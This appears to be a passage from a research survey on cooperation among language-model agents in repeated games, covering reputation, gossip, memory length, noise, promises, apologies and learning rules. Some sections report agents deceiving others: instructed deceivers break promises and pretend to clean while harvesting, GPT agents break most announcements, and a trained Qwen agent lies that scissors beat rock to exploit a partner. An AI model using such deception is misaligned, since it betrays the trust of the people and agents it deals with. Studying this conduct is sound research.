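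With changing partners and the short record, the average payoff fell from 0.54 to 0.41 to 0.32 as δ rose, although a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. The scoring method may partly explain this. Tewolde and colleagues ran a fixed number of rounds, 15 in the main experiment, instead of ending games at random, and gave each later round less weight according to δ. A higher δ gives late rounds more weight. If cooperation declined over the rounds, the score would fall as δ rose even if the models played exactly the same way at every δ.

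### Why selection favoured cooperation

In the six-model groups, the average payoff with repetition was 0.59. Tewolde and colleagues then calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models scored best. They gave the six models equal shares of a population and updated the shares 1,000 times. Each update raised or lowered a model's share depending on its average payoff against the current mix. The models did not learn between updates, because the calculation reused payoffs from games they had already played.

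The average payoff rose to 0.99 in repeated games but fell from 0.07 to 0.02 in single games. The same rule had opposite effects because different behaviour earned the most points in each setting. In a single game, a cooperator gives points to defectors and loses share to them. In a repeated game, a defector gains once and then loses its partner's cooperation, so models that can sustain cooperation with each other score highest. As their share grows, they meet each other more often, which raises their scores further.

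The change was largest in the traveller's dilemma. Under repetition, the average payoff rose from 3.08 points in the equal mix to 5.00, the payoff for full cooperation, after selection. Against that final population, Gemini with reasoning would earn 5.00 points and GPT-4o 2.86.

The figure of 0.99 describes only the models that survived selection, so it does not predict how a mixed group of agents would do on first meeting. It also depends on which models were in the starting population, because a new model that could exploit the survivors might undo the result. Selection favours cooperation only when enough further rounds are likely. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament with a 75 per cent chance of stopping, selection eliminated GPT-4o mini, which had cooperated almost throughout.

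Tewolde and colleagues could not make this calculation for reputation, where a model's payoff depends on the whole group and on the order in which its members meet.

### When a longer memory reduces cooperation

Remembering one round helps cooperation a lot, but Liu and colleagues found that remembering eighty often harms it. They tested seven open-weight models in the same four kinds of game, over as many as 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. Cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table gives cooperation rates, in per cent, for some of the larger declines and for Mistral's smaller one in the prisoner's dilemma.

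| | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 92 | 23 | 21 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Mistral-7B | 97 | 96 | 85 |
| Public goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 75 | 23 | 4 |
| Traveller's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 89 | 35 | 8 |
| Trust game, Gemma 3 12B | 51 | 32 | 10 |
| Trust game, GPT-OSS-120B | 93 | 58 | 7 |

The two prisoner's dilemma rows show the only declines in that game. The other five models cooperated in almost every round, however many past rounds they were shown. This agrees with *CoopEval*, where the length of the visible history hardly mattered in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it means that the effect occurs mostly in harder games.

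Liu and colleagues think that a long record draws a model's attention away from the future. They counted words in the models' written reasoning and compared forward-looking terms with terms about past events and risk. With 80 rounds visible, the share of forward-looking terms was 0.50 in the combinations where cooperation lasted and 0.34 in the others. As the history grew, words about betrayal and risk stayed about as common, but words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer, falling by 57 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning.

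A long record also keeps each defection visible for longer. One stray defection provokes retaliation, which enters the record too, and a model that reads 80 rounds of history may keep responding to both long after a model that reads two would have stopped. When Liu and colleagues paired agents with different memory lengths in the trust game, Llama 4 Scout, which saw 80 rounds, cooperated 28 percentage points less than its partner, which saw two.

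To test whether the record's content mattered or only its length, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation in the trust game rose substantially in all five models, so length alone was not the cause. But this does not show that the models' distrust was a mistake, because a player whose partner appears to have cooperated 78 times in a row has good reason to cooperate. A false record would also be a poor remedy in practice, because it would hide partners who really do exploit others.

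The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50 to nearly 100 per cent in that game, from 85 to 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game and from 17 to 96 per cent in the traveller's dilemma. The researchers chose the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98 per cent of them ended in cooperation, so Mistral may have learned to think ahead or simply to cooperate. Games against a partner who always defects would help show which, because a model that thinks ahead should soon stop cooperating with such a partner.

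Asking models for a move without written reasoning often reduced the decline too. In the trust game with 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 7 per cent of rounds when it reasoned first and in all of them when it did not. But without written reasoning, five of the seven models almost always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even when they could see no history. In that game at least, leaving out the reasoning seems to restore a habit of cooperating rather than an ability to reciprocate.

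A simpler remedy is to show agents only the last few rounds, since cooperation usually peaked when they saw five or fewer. But a very short history can also reduce cooperation. In the public goods game, Gemma cooperated in 74 per cent of rounds when it could see the last two rounds, and never when it could see only the last one. If all the players defect in a round and can see only that round, they have only defection to respond to.

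### Gossip in place of retaliation

Agents in a large group may seldom meet the same partner twice, so the victim of a defection may have no chance to retaliate. Other agents can retaliate on the victim's behalf if they learn of the defection. This is a form of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others.

Shuhui Zhu and colleagues studied reputation in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* using a donation game. In each round, a donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. The two then swap roles and move on to new partners, and no pair meets again. After each decision, the recipient posts a public message about the donor.

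Consider a donor with a clean record in a group that helps only those with clean records. If she helps, she pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. With a discount factor of δ, her expected total is

−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c)/(1 − δ²)

If she refuses, nobody helps her again and she has no reason to help anyone else, so her total is 0. Helping is at least as good when δb ≥ c, or

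δ ≥ c/b

If a donor gives up c = 1 point to bring the recipient b = 4, cooperation requires a discount factor δ of at least 1/4. Two permanent partners using grim trigger would face the same threshold in this game, so gossip that reaches everyone can fully replace direct retaliation. If each later donor knows about a player's refusals only with probability q, the condition becomes δ × q ≥ c/b. When nobody else hears about them, q is 0 and no discount factor is high enough. Zhu and colleagues proved that universal defection is then the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, even in a game without end.

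Their proof for gossip has a gap. In the strategy they describe, donors refuse to help anyone with a bad record, and recipients report every refusal. A donor who refused a known defector would therefore get a bad record herself. She would rather help, so the threat to refuse isn't credible. A rule that excuses donors for refusing defectors repairs the proof without changing the threshold. Tewolde and colleagues used such a rule in their proof about reputation.

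Gossip cannot sustain cooperation when players know which round is last. Through gossip, later players learn how a donor behaved, but a donor in the last round gains nothing from a good record because nobody will be left to reward it. Backward induction then rules out helping in every earlier round.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, four of which they class as chat models and four as reasoning models. The table shows the models' cooperation rates, in per cent, when told in the prompt that the game would continue indefinitely.

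| | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| *Chat models* | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0 | 94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 |
| *Reasoning models* | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 |

With gossip, the chat models cooperated 87 per cent of the time on average and the reasoning models 85 per cent. The two groups differed more when cooperating brought no advantage. Without gossip, all four reasoning models always defected, while two chat models sometimes cooperated. When the prompt gave the number of rounds, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, but some chat models still cooperated at high rates. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more responsive to incentives, not less cooperative in general.

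The prompts may have encouraged this. They described each agent as rational, self-interested and far-sighted, and told it to check whether deviating would raise its total payoff. When gossip was allowed, they also pointed out that messages might affect how others would later treat the agent. A model that follows such instructions closely will look strategic. Each agent also made only four decisions as a donor in a game, so the results are weak evidence of whether reputations would hold up over hundreds of rounds.

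The content of the messages also mattered. Recipients could praise, mock, complain, criticise or stay neutral. Reasoning models mostly criticised defectors, while chat models mostly described defections neutrally. When Zhu and colleagues limited messages to a 1 or a 0 with no agreed meaning, cooperation dropped sharply. A reputation system therefore needs a shared understanding of what its signals mean, as well as some protection against false reports.

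The two experiments differ too much to show that gossip works better than the plain records in *CoopEval*, which recovered a third of the possible gain or less. They tested different models in different games, and Zhu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, while Tewolde and colleagues used 0.8.

### Anonymous partners and the first defection

Embrey and colleagues found that people who play many games with a known last round gradually start defecting earlier. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same happened among language-model agents that could not recognise their partners from one game to the next. In each episode, every pair in a group of five copies of a model played one match, and the prompt gave the length of each match as exactly ten rounds. The agents could see the current match and a record of earlier episodes without players' names, so they could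 still learn how partners generally behaved.

Jung and colleagues found that cooperation broke down in varied ways, with no clean shift towards earlier defection. Some agents defected early, apparently at random, and others switched back and forth, much as human beginners do. All five models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones might learn more from the record.

Agents that could not recognise their partners could still influence each other through the general level of cooperation. In some groups, Jung and colleagues told two of the five agents to forgive occasional defections and not to exploit the final rounds. Among reasoning models, the other three agents cooperated 9 percentage points more and first defected 0.6 rounds later on average. Among models without a separate reasoning stage, the other three cooperated 10 points less and first defected 1.4 rounds earlier,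 possibly because they were taking advantage of partners that were slow to retaliate.

Jung and colleagues also tested reputation directly, in single games with strangers. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more with partners who had good records than with those who had bad ones, compared with 37 points for the other models. The models responded less to their own reputations than to their partners'. Telling an agent that future opponents would see its move raised cooperation by 12 points in reasoning models and 4 in the others.

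Qwen3-8B often failed to cooperate in longer games, and its written reasoning suggests why. In a match of 30 announced rounds, it let p be the chance that its opponent would cooperate, calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1, and chose to defect. This comparison is correct for a game played once, but in a repeated game it leaves out how the opponent will respond in later rounds.

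Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. With it, Qwen became much better at distinguishing between partners. The gap between its cooperation with generous opponents and with exploitative ones grew from 53 to 80 percentage points, and its first defections in the group games came later. The reminder did not help Llama 3.1 8B. Since the reminder changed neither the payoffs nor the number of rounds, Qwen must have been failing to account for later rounds that the prompt had already described. Hiding the last round would not correct that mistake, because a calculation that covers only the present round gives the same result whether or not the end is known.

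## Accidental defections and messages between agents

Players sometimes defect without meaning to. A person may press the wrong key, and a language model may give an answer that the program running the game can't read. Retaliating against an accidental defection may lead to further retaliation, but letting a defection pass may encourage a player who did it on purpose. Mistakes therefore weaken the connection between what a player chooses now and how her partner treats her later, even when the game is likely to last long.

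### How errors shorten the future

Suppose each move has a 10 per cent chance of turning into its opposite. Two grim-trigger players get through a round without an error 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time, so the first error comes after about five rounds on average. Both then defect for the rest of the game.

When δ is 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average. But cooperation carries over to the next round only if the game continues and neither player defects by accident, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. The players therefore attempt cooperation in only about 3.7 rounds on average, and each expects about 19 points instead of 30.

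A player gives up less by defecting now if she will probably lose her partner's cooperation soon anyway. With the standard payoffs, a 10 per cent error rate raises grim trigger's equilibrium threshold from 0.5 to about 0.64 and the risk-based threshold from 0.6 to about 0.78.

### Recovering from a mistake

In the table below, Anna and Ben use the same strategy, and Anna defects by accident in round two. Her move comes first in each cell, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

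| Round | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | D, D | C, D | D, D |
| 4 | D, D | D, C | C, C |
| 5 | D, D | C, D | C, C |

The tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating until another error happens, and that error is as likely to leave them both defecting as both cooperating. In a long enough game, they spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible outcomes and average 2.25 points, the same as if they had chosen each move at random. This happens however rare the errors are. Mahadew and Shock (2026) trace this weakness to work by Molander in 1985 in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*.

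Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, list three remedies for accidental defections: generosity, contrition, and "win-stay, lose-shift". Generous tit-for-tat randomly forgives some defections by cooperating after them. If both players forgive a quarter of defections, an error leads to an average of three retaliations before cooperation resumes.

Forgiveness also gives players more reason to defect deliberately. A player who defects once gains 2 points, then loses 3 in the next round if her partner retaliates. If the partner forgives with probability g, deterring her requires 3δ(1 − g) ≥ 2. Players can therefore forgive more often when the game is likely to last longer. Ignoring further errors, they can forgive up to 26 per cent of defections when δ is 0.9 but only 5 per cent when it is 0.7.

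Contrition means accepting one retaliation after a mistake without retaliating in turn. In the tit-for-tat column, a contrite Anna would cooperate in round four, and so would Ben. This works only if she knows that her own move went wrong.

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and switches after earning 0 or 1. Anna's accidental defection earns her 5, so she defects again, while Ben earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. But a constant defector can average 3 points a round against this strategy, just as it can against Claude's Forgiver strategy. Mahadew and Shock found that learning agents discovered and exploited this weakness.

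*Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?* (Imhof, Nowak and Fudenberg, 2007) studies an evolutionary model with errors. Win-stay, lose-shift prevails if the benefit of cooperation is above a critical value, and constant defection prevails below it. Tit-for-tat never prevails, but its presence lowers the critical value. According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, when players move in turn and make errors, every stable cooperative strategy that remembers one round must choose at random after mutual defection. Many AI agents respond to each other in turn, so a remedy designed for simultaneous moves may not suit them.

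### Telling an accident from a betrayal

A 10 per cent error rate is plausible for language models. Huynh and colleagues matched each of five recent models to the simple strategy its play most resembled. Grok 4.20 and Qwen3 235B departed from their matched strategies in about 7 per cent of rounds, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano in about 21 per cent. Some of these departures may have been deliberate, but a partner would find them as hard to interpret as errors.

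Software can also create defections that no agent chose, as it did with Kimi K2's empty answers. The simulations in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) count an answer as a defection if the program still can't read it after one retry. An agent can't show contrition for such a defection unless it sees how the program recorded its move.

Mahadew and Shock used Bayes' rule to work out when a player should treat a defection as an accident. Suppose that before the move she believed, with probability p, that her partner intended to cooperate, and that the error rate is ε. The probability of an accidental defection is then pε, and the probability of a deliberate one is (1 − p)(1 − ε). An accident is more likely only if p is greater than 1 − ε. With a 10 per cent error rate, she must have been more than 90 per cent sure that her partner intended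 to cooperate.

They also built learning agents that reason about intentions and had them play for 5,000 rounds. At an error rate of 5 per cent, two such agents cooperated more than agents that treated every move as intended. Between 10 and 15 per cent, their cooperation collapsed, and both cooperated in only a quarter of rounds. When one agent mistook an accident for hostility and retaliated, the other had real evidence of hostility, and its response confirmed the first agent's suspicion. This did not happen against tit-for-tat, which follows the same rule whatever its partner believes.

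Language models also adjust how much they forgive, though not always sensibly. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran a tournament in which a program that moved at random stayed in from start to finish. When OpenAI's model cooperated and its opponent defected, the model cooperated again 23 per cent of the time, up from 16 per cent in a less noisy tournament. The rate for Google's model rose from 3 to 11 per cent. But forgiving a random program gains nothing, because its next move doesn't depend on its opponent's moves.

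### Messages between Gemma agents

If agents can send messages, they don't have to infer from moves alone whether a partner's defection was an accident. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Chaipat Tirapongprasert, Rajarshi Das and Parijat Dube tested the effect of messages using copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google. The prompt gave the standard payoffs, a 70 per cent chance of another round and a warning that players sometimes make unintended moves. The program flipped 10 per cent of moves and ran every game for 30 rounds without telling the agents. In half the games, each agent could send one sentence per round, which its partner read before the next move.

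With a 10 per cent error rate, a δ of 0.7 is above grim trigger's equilibrium threshold of 0.64 but below the risk-based threshold of 0.78. Cooperation is therefore possible in theory, but defecting is safer against an unknown partner. Messages could help here because they can change what a player expects her partner to do.

Agents told only to maximise their own payoff returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9 per cent of the time without messages and 22 per cent with them. At those rates, an agent would wait an average of 11 rounds before trying to cooperate again without messages, and four to five with them. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round six to probe its partner. The two then retaliated out of step, like the tit-for-tat players in the table, and eventually both defected until the game ended. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and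 17, but one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both did so in round 18.

Recovery was still far from complete. Two of these neutral agents averaged 2.33 points a round in the payoffs that Tirapongprasert and colleagues used for an evolutionary calculation. That is close to tit-for-tat's long-run average of 2.25 and well below the 2.89 they would have earned if both had always tried to cooperate.

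Agents that the researchers told to deceive their partners broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, compared with 1 per cent for the neutral agents. In the two-player game, a partner could respond by defecting, and in the evolutionary calculation deceptive agents died out when messages were available. Deceptive agents did much better in a four-player game in which agents either harvested apples or cleaned up the pollution that stopped apples from growing. One deceiver playing with three agents told not to exploit others earned 3.76 points a round without messages and 7.13 with them. It could claim to be cleaning while it harvested, and the others could not stop cleaning without harming themselves.

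### Thirty rounds at a stated chance of 70 per cent

Every game in this experiment reached round 30. If each round had really carried a 70 per cent chance of another, games would have lasted 3.3 rounds on average, and only about one in 31,000 would have reached round 30.

An agent that is certain of the stated rule should put reaching round 20 down to luck and still expect only 2.3 more rounds. A more cautious agent would allow for the rule being wrong. Suppose it starts out 99 per cent sure of the rule and assigns the remaining 1 per cent to a game that is certain to last at least 30 rounds. By round 14 the two possibilities are about equally likely, and by round 20 the longer game has a probability of 90 per cent.

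The prompt showed the round number, so the agents could have reasoned this way. If they did, they were in effect playing with a hidden horizon for most of the game and had more future cooperation to protect than the prompt implied. Otherwise, they were basing their later moves on the false 70 per cent figure. The benefit of messages also depended on the extra rounds. If the 70 per cent chance had been real, most games would have ended before an agent that waits four or five rounds had tried to cooperate again.

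### Less conflict before anyone had read a message

Chupilkin added messages to the game about war, again without telling the agents how many periods there would be. The share of games that ended in war fell from 65 to 42.5 per cent. The drop was 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini, 40 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-5, while Claude Sonnet still had no wars.

The number of wars that began in period one fell from 51 to 33, which accounts for the whole improvement. The content of the messages can't explain this fall, because the agents could read each other's messages only from period two. Perhaps the agents expected to coordinate later and saw more value in keeping the peace until then, or perhaps a prompt that mentions communication encourages cooperation. Researchers could compare these explanations by having agents write messages that they know their partner will never see.

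### What a promise can change

In one of Chupilkin's games, a GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without first announcing "ATTACK NEXT ROUND". Nothing enforced the promise, and an agent that wanted to attack would do better to give no warning. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they aren't binding and sending them doesn't directly change anyone's payoff.

Cheap talk can still help players settle on one of several equilibria. Suppose δ is 0.75, nobody makes mistakes, and a promise raises a player's estimate of the chance that her partner plays grim trigger from 10 to 50 per cent. Her estimate now exceeds the 20 per cent she needs, so she has a reason to cooperate. If both players believe each other's promises, neither gains by breaking her own.

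When δ is 0.25, promises can't help, because defecting gives a higher payoff even if the partner is certain to play grim trigger. The same is true in a known last round. Promises are also weak evidence of intentions, because a player who plans to defect still wants her partner to cooperate and so has a reason to make the same promise.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in games with and without a reason to keep their word. In each of ten rounds, groups of five agents made private plans, announced their moves and then acted. The prompts did not include the number of rounds.

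In one game, each agent chose an effort from 0 to 5 and earned three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own. If the others choose 5, an agent earns 5 points by matching them and 4 by choosing 4, so it has no reason to break a promise to choose 5. Groups of Claude Opus 4.6 agents always did what they had announced and earned the maximum in every round.

In another game, five diners split a bill equally. Each earns 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but a diner always gains 3.8 points by ordering the expensive dish. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 97 per cent of their announcements and earned 2 points each. A threat of permanent retaliation deters a diner only if she expects at least 3.8 more rounds, and the prompts gave the agents no particular reason to expect that many.

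When Claude and GPT agents shared a table, they at first announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one about 90 per cent of the time. By the fourth round they were still ordering the expensive dish but announcing it truthfully. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they did not become more cooperative, and their earnings stayed at 2 points.

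A lone Llama 4 Maverick agent averaged 0.82 points among four GPT agents, who earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, who earned 2.62 each. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treated announcements as commitments while the other two models treated them as cheap talk. But in all-Llama groups, nearly all the agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, even in the first round. Llama may therefore have been inclined to order the cheap dish whatever the others announced.

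Models often broke promises in games with only one round. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues assigned announcements to nine models, which departed from them in 56.6 per cent of cases. Models might be less likely to keep to announcements they did not choose, but GPT-5.2 broke the ones it chose just as often in a game about ordering dinner.

### Apologies and compensation

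An apology is also cheap talk unless sending it lowers the sender's payoff. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents running the same model what had happened in the previous round and let them apologise before choosing their next moves. After defecting on a cooperator, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised. GPT-5.5 then cooperated 96 per cent of the time and its partner 66 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 99 per cent of the time and its partner only 46 per cent.

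The apologies may still have worked even though the partners retaliated. A contrite player cooperates after her mistake and accepts one retaliation, as many of these agents did. The experiment ended after that move, so we don't know whether the partners would have cooperated next. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent returned to cooperation after a rival controlled by the researchers betrayed it and then made a concession.

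Mistral Large 3 apologised even when its partner had been the one to defect. In all 30 such cases where the agents knew only the latest outcome, both apologised and then defected.

In a second experiment, agents could offer compensation with an apology by taking on part of their partner's penalty. Mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 or Gemini did this after a one-sided defection, but not when Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral did. The agents chose whether to offer compensation, so it may not have caused the cooperation. In principle, compensation can remove the incentive to defect, which words alone can't, if the defector must give up more than she gained. But if compensation is voluntary, a self-interested agent has no reason to offer it after a known last round.

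## Agents that learn by playing, and price collusion

Most of the language models described so far had finished training before they played, so a bad result in one game could change their play in the next only if the prompt included a record of it. Other agents learn by playing. They start with an arbitrary strategy, play thousands of games and keep adjusting it to earn more points. They don't reason from the theory of repeated games, so even when cooperation could be an equilibrium, they reach it only if their training happens to lead them there.

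### How the horizon enters training

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out moves and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor that the designer picks. As in the theory of repeated games, this factor reduces the weight of future rewards in the same way as the continuation probability, so δ can stand for both.

Designers usually stop training games after a fixed number of rounds, however, rather than at random, so each game has a last round whatever the discount factor. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents learn about such limits. In their simplest example, an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump into a trap. It earns 1 point for the jump but loses 1 point for every later step in the trap, so the best plan is to jump at the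 last moment. An agent can learn this if it sees how much time is left. Otherwise, it can do no better than stay put. In a harder task, a simulated one-legged robot that saw the remaining time learned to hop forward efficiently and then fall forward at the end to gain distance.

The same difference should appear in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent trains against grim trigger in games of exactly ten rounds, with δ close to 1. If it sees the round number, it can learn to cooperate nine times and then defect, for 32 points instead of 30. If it sees only the previous round's moves, it can't tell which round is the tenth. A first defection gains 2 points in round ten, breaks even in round nine and loses up to 16 points in earlier rounds. The average across the ten rounds is a loss of 7 points, so the agent should learn to cooperate throughout.

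An agent that can't tell the rounds apart may learn as if the ending were random. Many algorithms update their estimates after every round by adding the reward just received to the discounted value of the situation that follows, or to zero if the game is over. In ten-round games, another round follows nine times out of ten, so the agent learns the same values as it would if the game had a one-in-ten chance of ending after each round. It acts as if it expected nine more rounds. An algorithm that instead adds up the points earned by the end of each game arrives at the true average of 4.5 more rounds. Both figures are well above the one further round that makes cooperating with grim trigger worthwhile.

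Designers can also remove the last round from training. When time runs out, the algorithm adds an estimate of what the agent would have earned later instead of counting it as zero. Pardo and colleagues trained the hopping robot this way in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

Leaving the round number out of an agent's input does not always hide it. An agent that remembers the whole game can count the rounds, and if every training game has the same length, it can learn which round is last. A language model that reads the full history would learn this from thousands of ten-round games, even if no prompt stated the length. An organiser who wants to hide the last round from a learning agent therefore has to vary the length of the training games too.

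### Why independent learners often settle on defection

Researchers have trained pairs of agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma since at least the 1990s. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each move's value in each situation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) cite that work as evidence that small neural networks tend to end up always defecting when each learns independently.

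A high δ doesn't prevent this. Suppose Anna and Ben both start by moving at random, with the standard payoffs and a δ of 0.9. Ben cooperates half the time whatever Anna does, so defecting gains her 1.5 points now and doesn't reduce her later payoffs. If Anna moves at random in the next round, Ben's cooperation in that round is worth 3.5 points to her, or 3.15 after discounting. For cooperating now to be worthwhile, he would have to be about 48 percentage points more likely to cooperate after she cooperates than after she defects (1.5/3.15). At the start there is no such difference, so Anna learns to defect. Ben learns to defect for the same reason, so neither learns to reward the other's cooperation.

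Anna's estimate is correct for Ben as he is now. But she treats him as part of a fixed environment, even though her moves also affect what he learns.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, ran 50 pairs of independent learners that remembered only the previous round. Each agent scored −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, and δ was 0.96, far above the threshold of 1/2 at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation with these payoffs. The pairs ended up averaging −1.98 a round, which is almost complete defection. Backward induction can't explain this result, because the program calculated each agent's expected total for a game with no last round.

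### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues proposed a learning rule, called LOLA, that takes the partner's learning into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define Anna's and Ben's strategies, such as their chances of cooperating after each outcome, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected totals. If Anna uses LOLA, each update works as follows:

1. Anna predicts how Ben will change his strategy if he is an independent learner. He will take a small step, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, in the direction that raises his own total fastest. Here ∇₂ is the rate of change with respect to Ben's strategy and η is the size of his step.
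2. She works out how this step depends on θ₁, since her strategy determines which changes pay for Ben.
3. She adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), her total after Ben has learned, instead of her total against Ben as he is now.

This adds one term, proportional to (∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂, to the update Anna would make as an independent learner. The term multiplies how much a change in Ben's strategy would help her by how much her own strategy can influence that change. If she returns cooperation for cooperation, Ben's next step makes him more cooperative, which raises her total, a benefit that independent learning ignores.

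Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round, close to full cooperation, and 81 per cent of their play matched tit-for-tat. When they had to estimate the quantities in the formula from sampled games, the average fell to −1.17. The table shows an agent's score per round for each combination of its own learning rule and its partner's.

| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
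| **Learn independently** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **Use LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent earned more with LOLA against either kind of partner, and both agents did best when both used it. Choosing between these two learning rules is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma. A more elaborate version, which assumed its partner was using LOLA, gained nothing from looking further ahead and averaged −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent.

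The basic version of LOLA requires access to the partner's parameters, which a competitor would not normally reveal. In a game where two agents collect coins, and taking a coin of the other agent's colour lowers that agent's score, LOLA agents with this access chose their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. Agents that had to infer the partner's strategy from its moves did so about 60 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from collecting coins indiscriminately. The computation LOLA needs also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

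### Training language models in repeated dilemmas

Unlike agents that start from random moves, many language models cooperate before they are trained on the game, so reciprocity might survive independent learning. Piche and colleagues tested this with small open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the standard payoffs and a δ of 0.9. The prompts labelled the moves A and B and did not name the game.

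When each model learned only from its own points, its average payoff fell from above 1 to about 1, the payoff for mutual defection. This ordinary training removed the models' initial cooperation.

The researchers then tried Advantage Alignment, a cheaper method with the same aim as LOLA. It uses each agent's advantage, which measures how much better the rest of the game went after a move than it did on average. Ordinary training strengthens Anna's moves according to her own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment also counts Ben's, A₂:

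credit for Anna's move in round t = A₁(t) + βδA₂(t) × (discounted sum of A₁ over earlier rounds)

The number β sets the strength of the added term. Training strengthens moves that help Ben if the game has gone well for Anna so far, and moves that hurt him if it has gone badly. Anna learns to reward good treatment and punish bad, much as tit-for-tat does.

In a comparison averaged over three training runs, pairs of Qwen agents earned 2.96 points a round with the added term and 1.00 without it. In the main experiment, however, one of eight prisoner's dilemma runs was unstable, and two of eight bargaining game runs ended in lasting defection. The method also required access to both agents' rewards during training, though not afterwards.

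Every game lasted ten rounds, so the agents could have learned to defect in the last one. They apparently did not do so as a rule, since the average could not have exceeded 2.8 if both had always defected in round ten. This may be because the formula's added term depends on how earlier rounds went, so it still applies in round ten, when a player who cared only about her own points would defect. Changing what training rewards therefore seems to produce cooperation at the end without hiding the last round.

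Piche and colleagues also report no difference between training with fixed and random game lengths. This is unsurprising for independent learners, because they stop cooperating even in early rounds, which leaves little cooperation for a random ending to preserve.

In the bargaining game, an agent learned to exploit a partner that didn't retaliate. Each player had a private rock, paper or scissors hand. The player with the winning hand valued each coin at 10 points, and the other valued it at 1. The players exchanged messages and then proposed how to split ten coins. A Qwen agent that trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, learned to take a growing share of the points. It sometimes did so by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. When Qwen trained against a fixed agent that had learned through Advantage Alignment,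 it ended up cooperating, because being greedy earned it fewer points.

### Working out the partner's strategy during play

LOLA and Advantage Alignment both build the partner's interests or learning into the training rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning and got small neural networks to cooperate by changing which partners the networks played with.

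Each agent played half its games with another learner and half with simple programs, which cooperated after each outcome with a probability the researchers had drawn at random. The agent wasn't told which kind of partner it had, so it had to infer this from the partner's moves. With this mixture, agents learned to cooperate with other learners under both training algorithms the researchers tried. They learned to defect if they trained only with each other, or if they were told the partner's type at the start of each game.

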